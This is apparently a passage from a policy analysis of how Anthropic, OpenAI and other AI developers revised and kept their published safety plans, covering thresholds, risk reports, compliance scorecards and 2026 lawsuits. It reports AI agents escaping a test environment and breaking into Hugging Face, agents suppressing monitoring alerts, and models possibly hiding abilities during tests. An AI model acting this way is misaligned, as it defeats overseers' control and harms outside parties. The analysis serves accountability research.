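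OpenAI's capability thresholds also depend on decisions that only the company sees. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached the company's highest level of danger in cybersecurity. It based this conclusion on several days of internal tests and on expert assessments. OpenAI published the conclusion within a day of reaching it, but before then an outsider had no way of knowing that the question had come up.

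### How Anthropic's plan changed

Anthropic keeps old versions of its policy online and lists the changes, so its revisions are easier to trace than most developers'. The table shows changes that made the policy looser or narrower alongside those that made it stricter or easier to check.

| Version | Looser or narrower | Stricter or easier to check |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | Staff no longer have to use tests specified in advance; full assessments every six months instead of three | New threshold for AI that speeds up AI research; internal reports on abilities and safeguards |
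| 2.1, March 2025 | No promise to define tests for the next safety level in advance | New threshold for helping state weapons programmes |
| 2.2, May 2025 | Security standard no longer covers sophisticated insiders | None |
| 3.0, February 2026 | No general promise to pause training until safeguards are ready | Regular risk reports; public safety roadmap; external review in some cases |
| 3.1, April 2026 | None of substance | Clearer definition of the research threshold |
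| 3.2, April 2026 | None | Long-Term Benefit Trust can request external reviews and must approve the reviewers |
| 3.3, May 2026 | Narrower threshold for new kinds of biological and chemical weapons | None of substance |
| 3.4, July 2026 | Narrower research threshold; risk reports can be 30 days out of date; fully unredacted reports go to at least 200 employees instead of all staff with regular clearance | Company must disclose that it has made redactions |

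Anthropic made the change in version 2.2 in the same month that it first put its ASL-3 safeguards into effect. It argued that a stolen model was a less likely route to a biological weapon than a trick that got past its filters, and that few employees were capable of stealing one. That may be right, but the company narrowed the security standard just before it would have had to meet it.

The pledge to pause changed the most. Under version 2.1 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), a model needed the ASL-3 safeguards if it could significantly help someone with a basic technical education obtain and use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. If Anthropic couldn't put those safeguards in place immediately, its chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy could approve temporary measures that were equally protective. Without such measures, the company would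 withdraw the model or delete its weights, depending on which safeguard was missing. It would also pause the training of any equally capable model until it met the security standard.

Even this pledge had gaps. Anthropic had not yet defined the ASL-4 safeguards that more dangerous models would need, and a footnote let it lower its requirements if a rival passed a threshold without equivalent protection. Outsiders also couldn't see whether a model had become capable enough to need ASL-3 security. But if Anthropic had announced that a model needed it and then trained a stronger one without it, anyone could have recognised the breach.

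In the February 2026 rewrite, Anthropic separated what it would do itself from what it thought the whole industry should do. For example, if a model could help a well-funded team develop a new kind of biological weapon, Anthropic recommends that developers protect it with security roughly at the fourth of five levels defined by RAND, a research institute. Anthropic itself plans to apply protections "at least as strong as" its existing ASL-3 measures to a wider range of uses. It also publishes a safety roadmap, whose goals include recording all critical AI development work and searching the records for threats. The company will try not to weaken a goal merely because it failed to meet it.

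Anthropic gave several reasons for the rewrite. It argued that if one careful developer paused while others continued, the least careful companies would set the pace and the world might be less safe. It also said that no single company could provide some of the protections that future models would need. RAND judged that its highest security level, meant to stop the most capable state hackers, was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic had hoped that governments would step in by the time these protections were needed, but they had moved slowly. The company considered defining the higher safety levels so that it could easily meet them, but decided that this would defeat their purpose.

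These reasons justify relaxing the pledge at the higher levels better than dropping it altogether. By Anthropic's account, it introduced the ASL-3 safeguards without waiting for rivals and at reasonable cost. It could have kept the promise to pause at that level and admitted it could not make the same promise for ASL-4. But a company that openly withdraws a promise it doesn't expect to keep gives outsiders better information than one that leaves the promise in place.

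In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz objects more generally to how developers treat their thresholds. He expects that if a model technically crossed a threshold but seemed harmless, Anthropic or a rival would change the threshold or find another way around it. He also expects them to take precautions with an obviously dangerous model that technically fell short, and he thinks their release decisions have been good so far. But he thinks an if-then commitment is meant to bind a company even when it later considers the rule foolish, because a company rushing to release a model will find reasons to make an exception. If he is right, a reader can predict a developer's conduct better from its judgement than from its plan.

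Anthropic dropped the pledge less than two months after California began enforcing safety plans. The timing seems to fit the prediction that companies promise less once someone can punish them, but only weakly, because the fines are small and Anthropic doesn't treat this policy as its compliance document. There is also little sign that investors punished the company for the withdrawal, given the demand for shares in its public offering.

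### A threshold with three definitions

The threshold for AI that automates AI research has changed most often. In version 2.1, a model reached the lower of two research thresholds if it could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that it was getting harder to rule out with confidence that its models had reached this level, and two weeks later it replaced the definition.

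Under version 3.0, a model would cross the threshold if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Under version 3.1, the threshold was met if either models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or AI was progressing twice as fast as it would without AI's own contribution. In version 3.4, progress must also be twice the fastest sustained rate that Anthropic has seen without significant help from AI.

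*Illustration 6.* Anthropic measures progress partly by how much extra computing power would be needed for the same improvement. Suppose the fastest sustained rate before AI tools was a ninefold gain each year. Without the tools, progress would have slowed to threefold a year, but the tools keep it at ninefold. Two years at the slower rate would give the same gain as one year with the tools (3 × 3 = 9), so the tools have doubled the speed.

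| Version | Progress needed | Progress in the example | Doubling condition met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1 | 3 × 3 = 9-fold a year | 9-fold | Yes |
| 3.4 | 9 × 9 = 81-fold a year | 9-fold | No |

Anthropic narrowed this definition deliberately. It wants the threshold to mark the start of runaway self-improvement, and if AI merely offsets a slowdown, progress may continue at a steady rate. But the change also makes two duties elsewhere in the policy less likely to apply. Anthropic has to consider delaying development because it is in the lead, or commission an outside review of a heavily redacted risk report, only once a model crosses this threshold and counts as "highly capable".

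### OpenAI's clause on rivals

OpenAI also made its safeguards depend partly on its competitors. Under its earlier framework, it would not release a model whose risk was above "medium" (Fortune, 2025). In April 2025, it announced that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI promised to confirm first that the risk had changed, and to acknowledge the adjustment publicly. The adjustment must not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and OpenAI's safeguards must remain more protective than the other developer's.

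If two developers both followed this rule, it should prevent a race to the bottom. Suppose Birch stops 60% of serious misuse attempts and Alder stops 90%. Alder could drop to 70%, but Birch could not cite that as a reason to go below 60%, because it would first have to be safer than Alder. But nobody publishes comparable figures for safeguards. OpenAI would have to judge that its protections were still stronger, and outsiders could test that judgement only if OpenAI shared the evidence.

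Anthropic, by contrast, promises to match its competitors' protections if every competitor with highly capable models can show that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. If even one of them can't, the promise doesn't apply. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other circumstances too, but it isn't obliged to.

### The August 2026 risk report

Anthropic's second risk report shows that a developer can disclose a lot without letting readers verify its main conclusion. It covers misalignment, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), the company raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". The company also revealed an internal model, Model 2, that appears more powerful than any it has released.

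Some of the claims in the report rest on measurements and others mainly on judgement.

| Claim | Support | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|
| Model 2 is better than Mythos 5, a released model, at substituting for Anthropic's researchers | Test scores of 62.8% and 50.3% | Little, because Anthropic doesn't plan to release Model 2 |
| Filters against biological weapons did not run on contractors' chats for eleven months | A count of 133 million exchanges | Nothing without the company's logs |
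| Models are unlikely to be good at acting covertly | Tests of hidden reasoning and concealment | Similar tests on released models |
| The risk from automated research is low | Mainly judgement, since the best task-based tests no longer distinguish between strong models | The reasoning |
| Misalignment that appears only in certain situations is unlikely to do great harm | Mainly Anthropic's experience, in Mowshowitz's view | The reasoning |

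The gap in the filters is probably the most useful disclosure in the report. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* treats it as more serious than the change in the misalignment rating, which got most of the press coverage. After disclosing the gap, Anthropic revised its earlier assessment of the risk from known kinds of chemical and biological weapons, according to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on a personal blog. Anyone who relied on the February report would have believed the filters covered more traffic than they did.

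For misalignment, Anthropic breaks the risk into parts. For each kind, it considers the probability that the problem exists (*p*), the harm it would cause (*h*), and the share of that harm its safeguards would fail to prevent (*u*). The expected harm is then

*p* × *h* × *u*,

and the total risk is the sum over all kinds. Mowshowitz accepts the formula but doubts that it helps, because nobody can measure the parts.

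Suppose staff can only estimate each of the three quantities to within a range whose highest value is ten times its lowest. The highest possible product is then 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 times the lowest. If the lowest product corresponds to a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe, the highest corresponds to one in a thousand. Readers can use the formula to find where they disagree with the company, but an answer of "low" is still not a measurement.

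Anthropic acknowledges that many of its claims would fail if its models were good at acting covertly. Its evidence that they aren't comes largely from tests, and a model with that ability might hide it during a test. The company's monitoring of its models is meant to be a second line of defence. Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic once failed to notice, until events at OpenAI prompted a review, that models under test had unintended internet access on 141,006 occasions.

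In its system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic attributes the rise in the misalignment rating to greater uncertainty after it disclosed incidents in cybersecurity tests. A model crossing a threshold was not the cause. According to Mowshowitz, the argument in the August report pointed to "very low", and the company chose "low" as a precaution. That seems sensible, but another company could have left the rating unchanged on the same evidence.

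Anthropic also admitted that staff had trained a model directly on misaligned behaviour during a production run, and had let AI agents with access to sensitive resources run without monitoring. A company that only wanted to look careful would have had good reason to leave these mistakes out, so the admissions make the rest of the report more believable. Mowshowitz, who had been sceptical of risk reports, changed his mind partly because Anthropic disclosed so much voluntarily. But his praise assumes that the company was "not silently omitting the worst of it", which readers can't check.

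Readers also can't see the redacted passages. The policy allows Anthropic to remove text for legal reasons, to protect its intellectual property or people's privacy, or to prevent harm. Anthropic must disclose that each redaction exists and aims to justify it briefly. When it redacted an earlier report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, it gave an internal team that tests its arguments access to the missing text, and planned to give some outside reviewers access too. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) had a redacted appendix. METR, an outside reviewer with some non-public information, concluded in its review of the section on automated research that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion.

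### How much vagueness the science excuses

Developers have a reasonable defence for some of their vague wording, because a precise rule can make the tests worse even if it makes the plan easier to enforce. Anthropic's first policy specified how much computing power staff should use to draw out a model's abilities (1% of the total) and how large a safety margin the tests should allow for. Outsiders could in principle have checked such rules, but the company found that specific methods went out of date as research advanced. Its three-month test schedule also led staff to run frequent tests when they could have been improving them.

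Precise thresholds can also be wrong. Anthropic used three successive definitions of its research threshold in under five months and concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". If Anthropic had been unable to change the first definition, it might have had to treat a harmless model as dangerous, or a dangerous one as harmless.

But a company can decide what it will do about an inconclusive test before the science is mature. Version 2.1 required Anthropic to act as though a model had crossed a threshold unless it could show that the model was safely below it. A model crosses the current research threshold, by contrast, only if Anthropic determines that it has. OpenAI's announcement about Astra followed the more cautious approach of version 2.1, because the company responded when it could no longer rule the danger out.

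A developer can state who will run a test, by what date, and whether the public will see the result, even when the meaning of the score is uncertain. That uncertainty is not a good reason to leave these details out of a plan.

The argument that details help attackers is stronger for some details than for others. A description of how a filter recognises dangerous requests could help someone evade it. The percentage of attacks it stopped last month would help attackers much less, and the public would learn more from it. Timing also matters. If Anthropic had known about the gap in its filters and announced it in January 2026, it could have drawn attention to an unprotected route. That danger had largely passed once the gap closed in April, and the company told the public in August. It could promise to disclose any similar gap within a fixed number of days after repairing it. Outsiders could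 at least partly check whether it kept that promise, and the disclosure would not give attackers a way in.

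## Whether companies did what they had published

Some promises can be checked from public evidence. Anyone can see whether a company has published a promised report, and a company that pays outsiders to find flaws has to advertise the reward. Researchers have used this kind of evidence to compare companies' conduct with their promises. In 2026, state governments also demanded internal records, and several of them sued.

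### Scoring promises against public evidence

The most direct comparison covers the White House commitments, which sixteen companies had signed by July 2024. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company reports its safety evaluations. Two researchers answered every question for every company, using only what the company had published by the end of 2024. A company earned a point for each question where they found enough evidence that it had kept that part of the commitment.

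The average score was 53.3%. OpenAI came first with 25 of the 30 points (83.3%) and Apple last with 13.3%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, averaged 74.4%, compared with 40.7% for the other ten companies. Companies did worst on protecting the weights of unreleased models, with an average of 17%. (The paper's results section gives 22.9%, but only the lower figure matches the individual scores.) Eleven companies got no points for this commitment, and only Anthropic showed that it had a programme to detect threats from its own staff.

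Some points were easy to earn. Companies averaged 92.2% on labelling AI-made images and sound, but half of them got full marks because they made no models that produce either. The researchers also gave credit for a constructive step even if a company's other conduct contradicted it. Meta earned a point for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organisations, although encryption prevents anyone from detecting images of child abuse on its platforms.

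The two researchers initially agreed on 363 of the 480 answers, or about 76%. They would have agreed on about 240 if each had awarded points at random to 53% of the questions. They settled their disagreements by discussion and attributed many of them to vague commitments, such as the promise to work on "advancing privacy", which almost any company would meet in some way.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is broader and more recent. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns against large-scale risks from technology, collected evidence on nine companies up to June 3, 2026, and sorted it into 37 indicators in six areas. Seven outside experts graded the areas they knew best, from F (0) to A+ (4.3). Anthropic got the highest overall score, 2.66 or a C+, and the French company Mistral got the lowest, 0.33. The nine scores averaged 1.27, about a D+. The companies did worst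 on existential safety, which covers their plans for controlling AI far more capable than today's. No company got more than a D+ in that area, and six failed.

In one of the six areas, the experts graded the text of safety plans. The area closest to what companies actually did is risk assessment, in which the experts graded the tests companies had run on their current best models. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C+, Meta a D+ and xAI a D-. The other four companies failed.

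*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* scores companies from 0 to 100 on how much they reveal about their models. Thirteen companies averaged 41. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and the image company Midjourney each scored 14. Companies revealed least about their training data, the computing power they used, and what happened to their models after release.

The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024 and then fell in 2025, but these changes are hard to interpret. The researchers gathered public information themselves in 2023 but asked companies to submit reports in 2024. Those reports included new information on an average of about 17 of the 100 indicators. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) treats the 21-point rise as a sign that the index, along with other pressures, makes companies more open. That may be right, but a company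 could gain those points by describing what it already did. The fall in 2025 is no better as evidence of conduct, because the researchers had replaced the indicators early that year. They had said in *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) that later editions would adjust the indicators as the technology changed.

| | Companies | How points are given | Average | Range | Weakest area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
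| White House commitments, Wang and colleagues | 16 | 30 yes-or-no questions | 53.3% | 13.3% to 83.3% | Protection of model weights |
| AI Safety Index, Future of Life Institute | 9 | Expert grades from 0 to 4.3 | 1.27 | 0.33 to 2.66 | Existential safety |
| *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* | 13 | Points out of 100 | 41 | 14 to 95 | Training data, computing power, use after release |

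The Seoul commitments should be the easiest to check, because the companies promised to publish a safety plan by a fixed date in February 2025. The list of signatories grew from sixteen to twenty. METR's 2025 comparison of safety plans covered twelve companies, all of them signatories, so at least eight of the twenty had published nothing that METR counted as a plan. xAI met the deadline only with a draft, which applied to unspecified future models. It promised a final version within three months but published it after six.

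The Chinese company Z.ai, which signed in Seoul under its earlier name, Zhipu, still had no published plan in July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute. The institute also urged Mistral, another signatory, to publish a full plan. But Mistral has signed the EU's code of practice, under which it gives its plan to the AI Office and may have to publish little or nothing, so it could have a detailed plan that the public has not seen.

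### Silence and non-compliance

All three scorecards may underrate companies like Mistral, because graders can only give credit for what they can find. Wang and colleagues point out that only one of the eight White House commitments required companies to publish anything, so a company could have kept the other seven and scored zero on them. A company may also have a good reason not to describe its security in detail, since doing so could help a thief.

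*Illustration 7.* Suppose that only eight of sixteen companies protect their models' weights properly, and only five of those eight publish evidence that they do.

| | Publish evidence | Publish nothing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protect their weights | 5 | 3 | 8 |
| Don't protect their weights | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Score | 1 | 0 | |

Five of the 16 companies get full marks and eleven get zero, so the average score is 31%, although half of the companies keep the promise. Three of the eleven are as careful as the top five but haven't published their evidence. If they publish it the following year, the average rises to 50% without any company changing its security. The average also rises to 50% if three of the careless companies publish false claims instead, and graders who rely on public documents can't distinguish the two cases.

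The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it can't verify companies' claims and has to assume their official reports are truthful. It tries to fill some gaps with a questionnaire, which five of the nine companies returned in 2026. For the first time, xAI did not return it, and its overall grade fell from D to F. The grade may have fallen because xAI's safety work deteriorated, or only because the company told the graders less.

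A low score is therefore good evidence that outsiders can't confirm a company's safety work, but weaker evidence that the company isn't doing it. The scores also don't show whether a promise caused the conduct they record. Companies that signed the White House commitments in the first round averaged 69.0%, compared with 44.6% for those that signed two months later. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better. They recommend that, six months after making a promise, companies report what they did differently because of it.

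### Safety reports that came late or never

Under the White House commitments, companies promised to publish reports on all significant new models within the agreement's scope, and these reports would cover the safety tests they had run. The Seoul signatories promised to be publicly transparent about how they carried out their commitments. In 2025, three leading developers released prominent products before publishing a safety report, or without one.

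| Product and release date | Safety report | Company's answer |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's deep research, a tool that searches the web and writes reports, February 2 | About three weeks later | It had tested the product before launch |
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, March 25 | About three weeks later | The release was experimental |
| OpenAI's GPT-4.1, April 14 | No system card | The model was not a frontier model |
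| xAI's Grok 4, July 9 | About six weeks later | It had tested the model for dangerous abilities, according to its safety adviser |

Google's answer, that Gemini 2.5 Pro was still "experimental", was the weakest. Thousands of people could already use the model, and the label did not make it any safer. In August 2025, sixty British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking the Seoul commitments over the release. Google replied that it was honouring them and that the model had passed rigorous safety checks.

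OpenAI had a better argument for not reporting on GPT-4.1, because the White House commitments covered only models more powerful than those already available, and OpenAI's own reasoning models were stronger. But OpenAI decided which of its models counted as frontier models, much as Google decided which releases counted as experimental, and companies can easily avoid a reporting duty when they choose the labels that trigger it.

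None of these promises set a deadline, so a report published three weeks after release may have met their terms. It still didn't serve their purpose, because customers had to decide whether to use the model before they could read the test results. The delays don't prove that anyone skipped a test. xAI could have finished testing Grok 4 in June and spent the summer writing up the results, or it could have run some tests after critics complained.

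### Breaches that Anthropic reported

Anthropic has published more about its own lapses than most developers, so its record looks worse than that of a company that published nothing. Besides the late tests and weak elicitation it reported in October 2024, Anthropic had replaced some of the provisional tests named in its first policy, and the policy did not make clear how or where staff should record such changes.

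The company answered that it had used the three extra days to improve the tests, that the replacements were more accurate, and that its models were still far from the thresholds. These explanations are plausible and the lapses were small, but outsiders had only the company's statements to rely on.

The eleven-month gap in Anthropic's biological weapons filters was more serious. It ended in April 2026, so it must have begun around May 2025, when Anthropic announced that its ASL-3 safeguards were in effect. No scorecard could have revealed the gap before Anthropic did, because every grader worked from the company's documents.

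It is more useful to compare developers on whether they look for breaches of their plans, how soon they report them, and whether the same kind of breach happens again than on how many breaches they have admitted. A ranking by admitted breaches would put Anthropic near the bottom, below companies that may never have compared their work with their plans.

### The GPT-5.3-Codex complaint

California's SB 53 made this kind of dispute a legal matter, and the first public test came about five weeks after the law took effect. On February 5, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software and the first that OpenAI treated as "High" in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. As Fortune (2026) summarises it, OpenAI promises not to release a model with a high risk rating until it has put safeguards in place.

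OpenAI did apply some safeguards against people who want to misuse the model. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, the company trained the model to refuse clearly malicious requests, such as requests to steal passwords. Classifiers also monitored for suspicious activity and sent risky requests to GPT-5.2, an older and less capable model.

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed that OpenAI broke California's AI safety law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework calls for. Nolan (2026) explains in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that these safeguards are meant to stop a model with high cyber ability from deceiving its developers, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do.

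OpenAI did not claim to have applied these measures. It read the clause as requiring them only when high cyber ability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It had judged from its tests and the opinions of internal experts that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this autonomy. OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the point in the safety report it published with the model.

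This reading makes some practical sense, because a model that can work alone for only a few minutes has less opportunity to sabotage anything. But OpenAI admitted that it had no definitive measure of long-range autonomy and relied on substitute tests. The Midas Project argued that these tests couldn't rule out long-range autonomy, since an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped public rankings for completing tasks independently.

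OpenAI says in the model's system card that it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the High threshold for cybersecurity, but assumed as a precaution that it had. It also had no definitive evidence about autonomy, but there it assumed that the model fell short. If OpenAI had been as cautious about autonomy as it was about cybersecurity, it would have needed the disputed safeguards even under its own reading of the clause.

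OpenAI's defence is also weaker because outsiders learned how it read the clause only after the model was on sale. Nathan Calvin of Encode, a group that campaigns for AI regulation, thought the framework's wording was clear and that OpenAI should have followed its plan or changed it before the release, which SB 53 would have allowed. The Midas Project's founder, Tyler Johnston, called the apparent breach especially embarrassing because the law requires so little: a company can adopt whatever plan it likes, as long as it follows the plan and describes it honestly.

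A court would have to decide what the clause means and then whether the model had long-range autonomy, for which there is no agreed test. The Attorney General's office would not tell Nolan whether it was investigating. By early December 2026, California had taken no public action over the complaint. Officials may have rejected it, still be studying it, or have turned to the more serious events of the summer, so the lack of public action isn't a ruling in OpenAI's favour.

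### The states' cases and the federal inquiry

Those events began in July, when OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves) escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On August 4, a coalition of fifteen states wrote to OpenAI, accusing it of failing to confirm that the test environment was actually isolated (Iowa Department of Justice, 2026).

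California opened a formal investigation and served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of September. The California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) said the state was also monitoring whether the rest of the industry complied with California law. OpenAI's spokesperson told CBS News that the company looked forward to providing information and had already strengthened its safeguards (*California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*).

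Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on November 16. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI gave the public misleading assurances that it tested its models in secure environments with robust monitoring. It also alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies" and missed or ignored signs that its agents had escaped. OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit seemed to single out one company over a problem that every major developer had found, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

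California's allegation against OpenAI comes close to the central question of whether developers follow their published safety plans, because the state is comparing what the company told the public with what it did. But an internal policy isn't necessarily the published plan, so proving the allegation may not show that OpenAI broke its Preparedness Framework.

The state also didn't bring a separate claim under SB 53. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* describes two claims, one for public nuisance (conduct that harms a whole community) and one under the state's Unfair Competition Law. That law bans unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices, so a breach of SB 53 could still count as an unlawful practice. Under these older laws, a judge can order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits, whereas SB 53 provides only for fines.

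*Illustration 8.* California is seeking $2,500 from each defendant for each violation it proves. It has named two parts of OpenAI as defendants, and OpenAI has told the state that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during tests. If a court counted 80 violations by each defendant, the penalties would total $400,000, less than half the maximum for a single violation of SB 53. But California courts have sometimes counted a violation for every customer a company misled. If a court did that here and found a million misled customers, the penalty would be $2.5 billion for each defendant.

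The 80 cases are OpenAI's own count of losses of control, not confirmed attacks. No court has ruled on either claim. According to California, OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively. If the case continues, the state could obtain logs and messages showing whether staff followed the company's policies, which would be better evidence than any scorecard has been based on.

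Eight other states had sued OpenAI on October 14, each in its own courts: Iowa, Kansas, Nebraska, West Virginia, Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho and Montana (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026, *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws*). The states allege that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as safe while the chatbot reinforced users' delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and exposed children to harm. According to Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?*, OpenAI answered that no system was perfect and that it had introduced protections for different age groups.

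These suits mostly concern ordinary consumer protection, and OpenAI could lose all of them without having broken its safety plan, which deals with large-scale harm. The one overlap is self-improvement, a danger that the plan also covers. The states want a court to restrict OpenAI's work on models that can improve themselves unless the company can ensure that they are aligned with human values, according to Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026). A judge could therefore set a stricter condition than OpenAI set for itself. Florida, which sued over similar allegations in June, has also asked for a temporary order barring OpenAI from working on frontier models without outside oversight, according to Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks*.

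Federal action has been more limited. An official at the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, confirmed to Reuters on September 30 that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. The commission can act against deceptive business practices, so it may be able to act against a company that did not keep a published safety promise. Being investigated does not mean that a company has been accused of wrongdoing.

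Four non-profits also sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in November. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) alleges that the companies have no realistic plan to prevent harm from their models and no reliable way to control them. Unlike the Attorney General, private plaintiffs under this law must show that they lost money or property, which may be difficult when the main danger is in the future.

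| Action | Law | Connection to a safety plan | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Midas Project's complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex, February | SB 53 | Direct | No public action by the state |
| Federal Trade Commission inquiry, confirmed in September | Consumer protection | Unknown | No public finding |
| Eight states' suits, October | Consumer protection and nuisance | Slight | Allegations only |
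| Four non-profits' suit, November | Unfair competition | Alleges that the companies have no realistic plan | Allegations only |
| California's suit, November | Unfair competition and nuisance | Alleges misleading safety claims and breach of internal policies | Allegations only |

No fine under SB 53 or the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models had become public by then. SB 53 had been in force for eleven months, and the European Commission had been able to enforce the EU rules for only four, so the absence of fines doesn't show that companies complied. Still, a developer deciding whether to follow its plan has no example of a company fined for breaking one.

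The plaintiffs rely heavily on what the companies disclosed. California cites OpenAI's report that agents inside the company had suppressed monitoring alerts. The non-profits cite Anthropic's warning to investors that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic accident. Lawyers at both companies could reasonably conclude that candid reports help the other side in court. But withholding information also carries legal risk, since California accuses OpenAI of withholding it from investigators.

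### After publication became mandatory

The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all published or updated fuller plans as legal deadlines for publication approached in the United States and Europe. It also found that the first four had weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause on their own, which were among their most demanding promises. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) interprets this as the voluntary system eroding before governments had a durable replacement.

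Companies' conduct is harder to assess. The institute's grades allow a rough before-and-after comparison, because it published the previous edition in December 2025, just before SB 53 took effect. Of the eight companies in both editions, only Meta got a higher grade, while three got the same grade and four got a lower one.

| | Higher grade | Same grade | Lower grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five American-owned companies | Meta | Anthropic, Google DeepMind | OpenAI, xAI |
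| Three Chinese companies | None | Alibaba Cloud | Z.ai, DeepSeek |

If the law had improved conduct, the American companies should have done better than the Chinese ones. They did so only slightly, and with eight companies the difference could easily be chance. The comparison may also understate the law's effect. SB 53 had been in force for only five months when the institute stopped collecting evidence, and it may apply to Alibaba too, whose revenue is far above the legal minimum. The institute had added two indicators, on safety incidents and military use, and one expert, so a company's grade could have fallen while its safety tests stayed the same.

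No published study has separated the law's effect on what developers publish from its effect on how they act. Researchers could start by measuring the delay between a model's release and its safety report. California now requires the report no later than the release, so the delays of three to six weeks in 2025 should have disappeared for the models the law covers. OpenAI published its report on GPT-5.3-Codex with the model, but one release isn't enough to show a change. A list of every major release in 2025 and 2026 would show whether reports now arrive on time, and whether developers have started describing more of their models as minor updates that don't need a report.

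Reports published on time would not show whether companies also test more. To find out, researchers would need the dates on which staff ran each test, for models released before and after January 2026. If tests that used to finish after a launch now finish before it, the law has probably changed how companies work. Developers have these records, but few have published them.

From January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly summary of the safety incidents that developers and the public report to it. The summaries will combine the incidents and leave out the companies' names, so readers can see whether the total is rising but not which developers broke their plans.

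## Training and release decisions that followed a plan's thresholds

The best public evidence that safety plans change how companies work comes from individual decisions in which a developer accepted a burden soon after a model reached a published threshold. Compliance records alone can't establish that. Anthropic and OpenAI have made several such decisions since May 2025. The plan probably changed the outcome in some of them, but in several of the most burdensome, the developer acted on a judgement that no published rule required.

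### How to trace a decision to a plan

A plan is more likely to have caused a decision if the company published the rule beforehand, the rule's trigger occurred, the company then made a sacrifice the rule called for, and other explanations fit less well. Those explanations usually include a recent security scare, fear of lawsuits, a wish for good publicity, and a shortage of computing power that might have delayed the model anyway.

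Political scientists use similar reasoning to explain single events. In his *Guide to Methods for Students of Political Science* (1997), Stephen Van Evera distinguishes hoop tests, which an explanation must pass to remain plausible, from smoking-gun tests, which nearly prove an explanation that passes them. The date of the rule is a hoop test, because a rule written after the decision can't have caused it, but an earlier date proves little. A manager's message complaining that only the plan was stopping the launch would be a smoking gun, but outsiders rarely see such messages. Most public evidence is weaker, and its value depends on how well it separates the possible motives for a decision.

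*Illustration 9.* Suppose an observer thinks it equally likely that a developer follows its safety plan and that it only wants good publicity. A developer that follows its plan has an 80% chance of putting misuse filters on a dangerous model, and one that only wants publicity has a 40% chance. If the filters appear, the observer should raise the probability that the developer follows its plan from 50% to 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.4), or 67%. Suppose the developer instead limits how fast data can leave its servers, which makes the model's weights harder to steal. Few customers would notice, so the chances are 60% for a developer that follows its plan and 10% for one that only wants publicity. The probability then rises from 50% to 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.1), or 86%.

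The table applies the tests to eight decisions.

| Decision | Did a published threshold cover it? | Did the company treat the threshold as crossed? | Strongest rival explanation | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic adds ASL-3 safeguards to Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Yes | Yes, as a precaution | Any careful developer would have added filters | Mostly the plan |
| OpenAI adds biology safeguards to ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | Yes | Yes, as a precaution | Anthropic had just done the same | Probably the plan |
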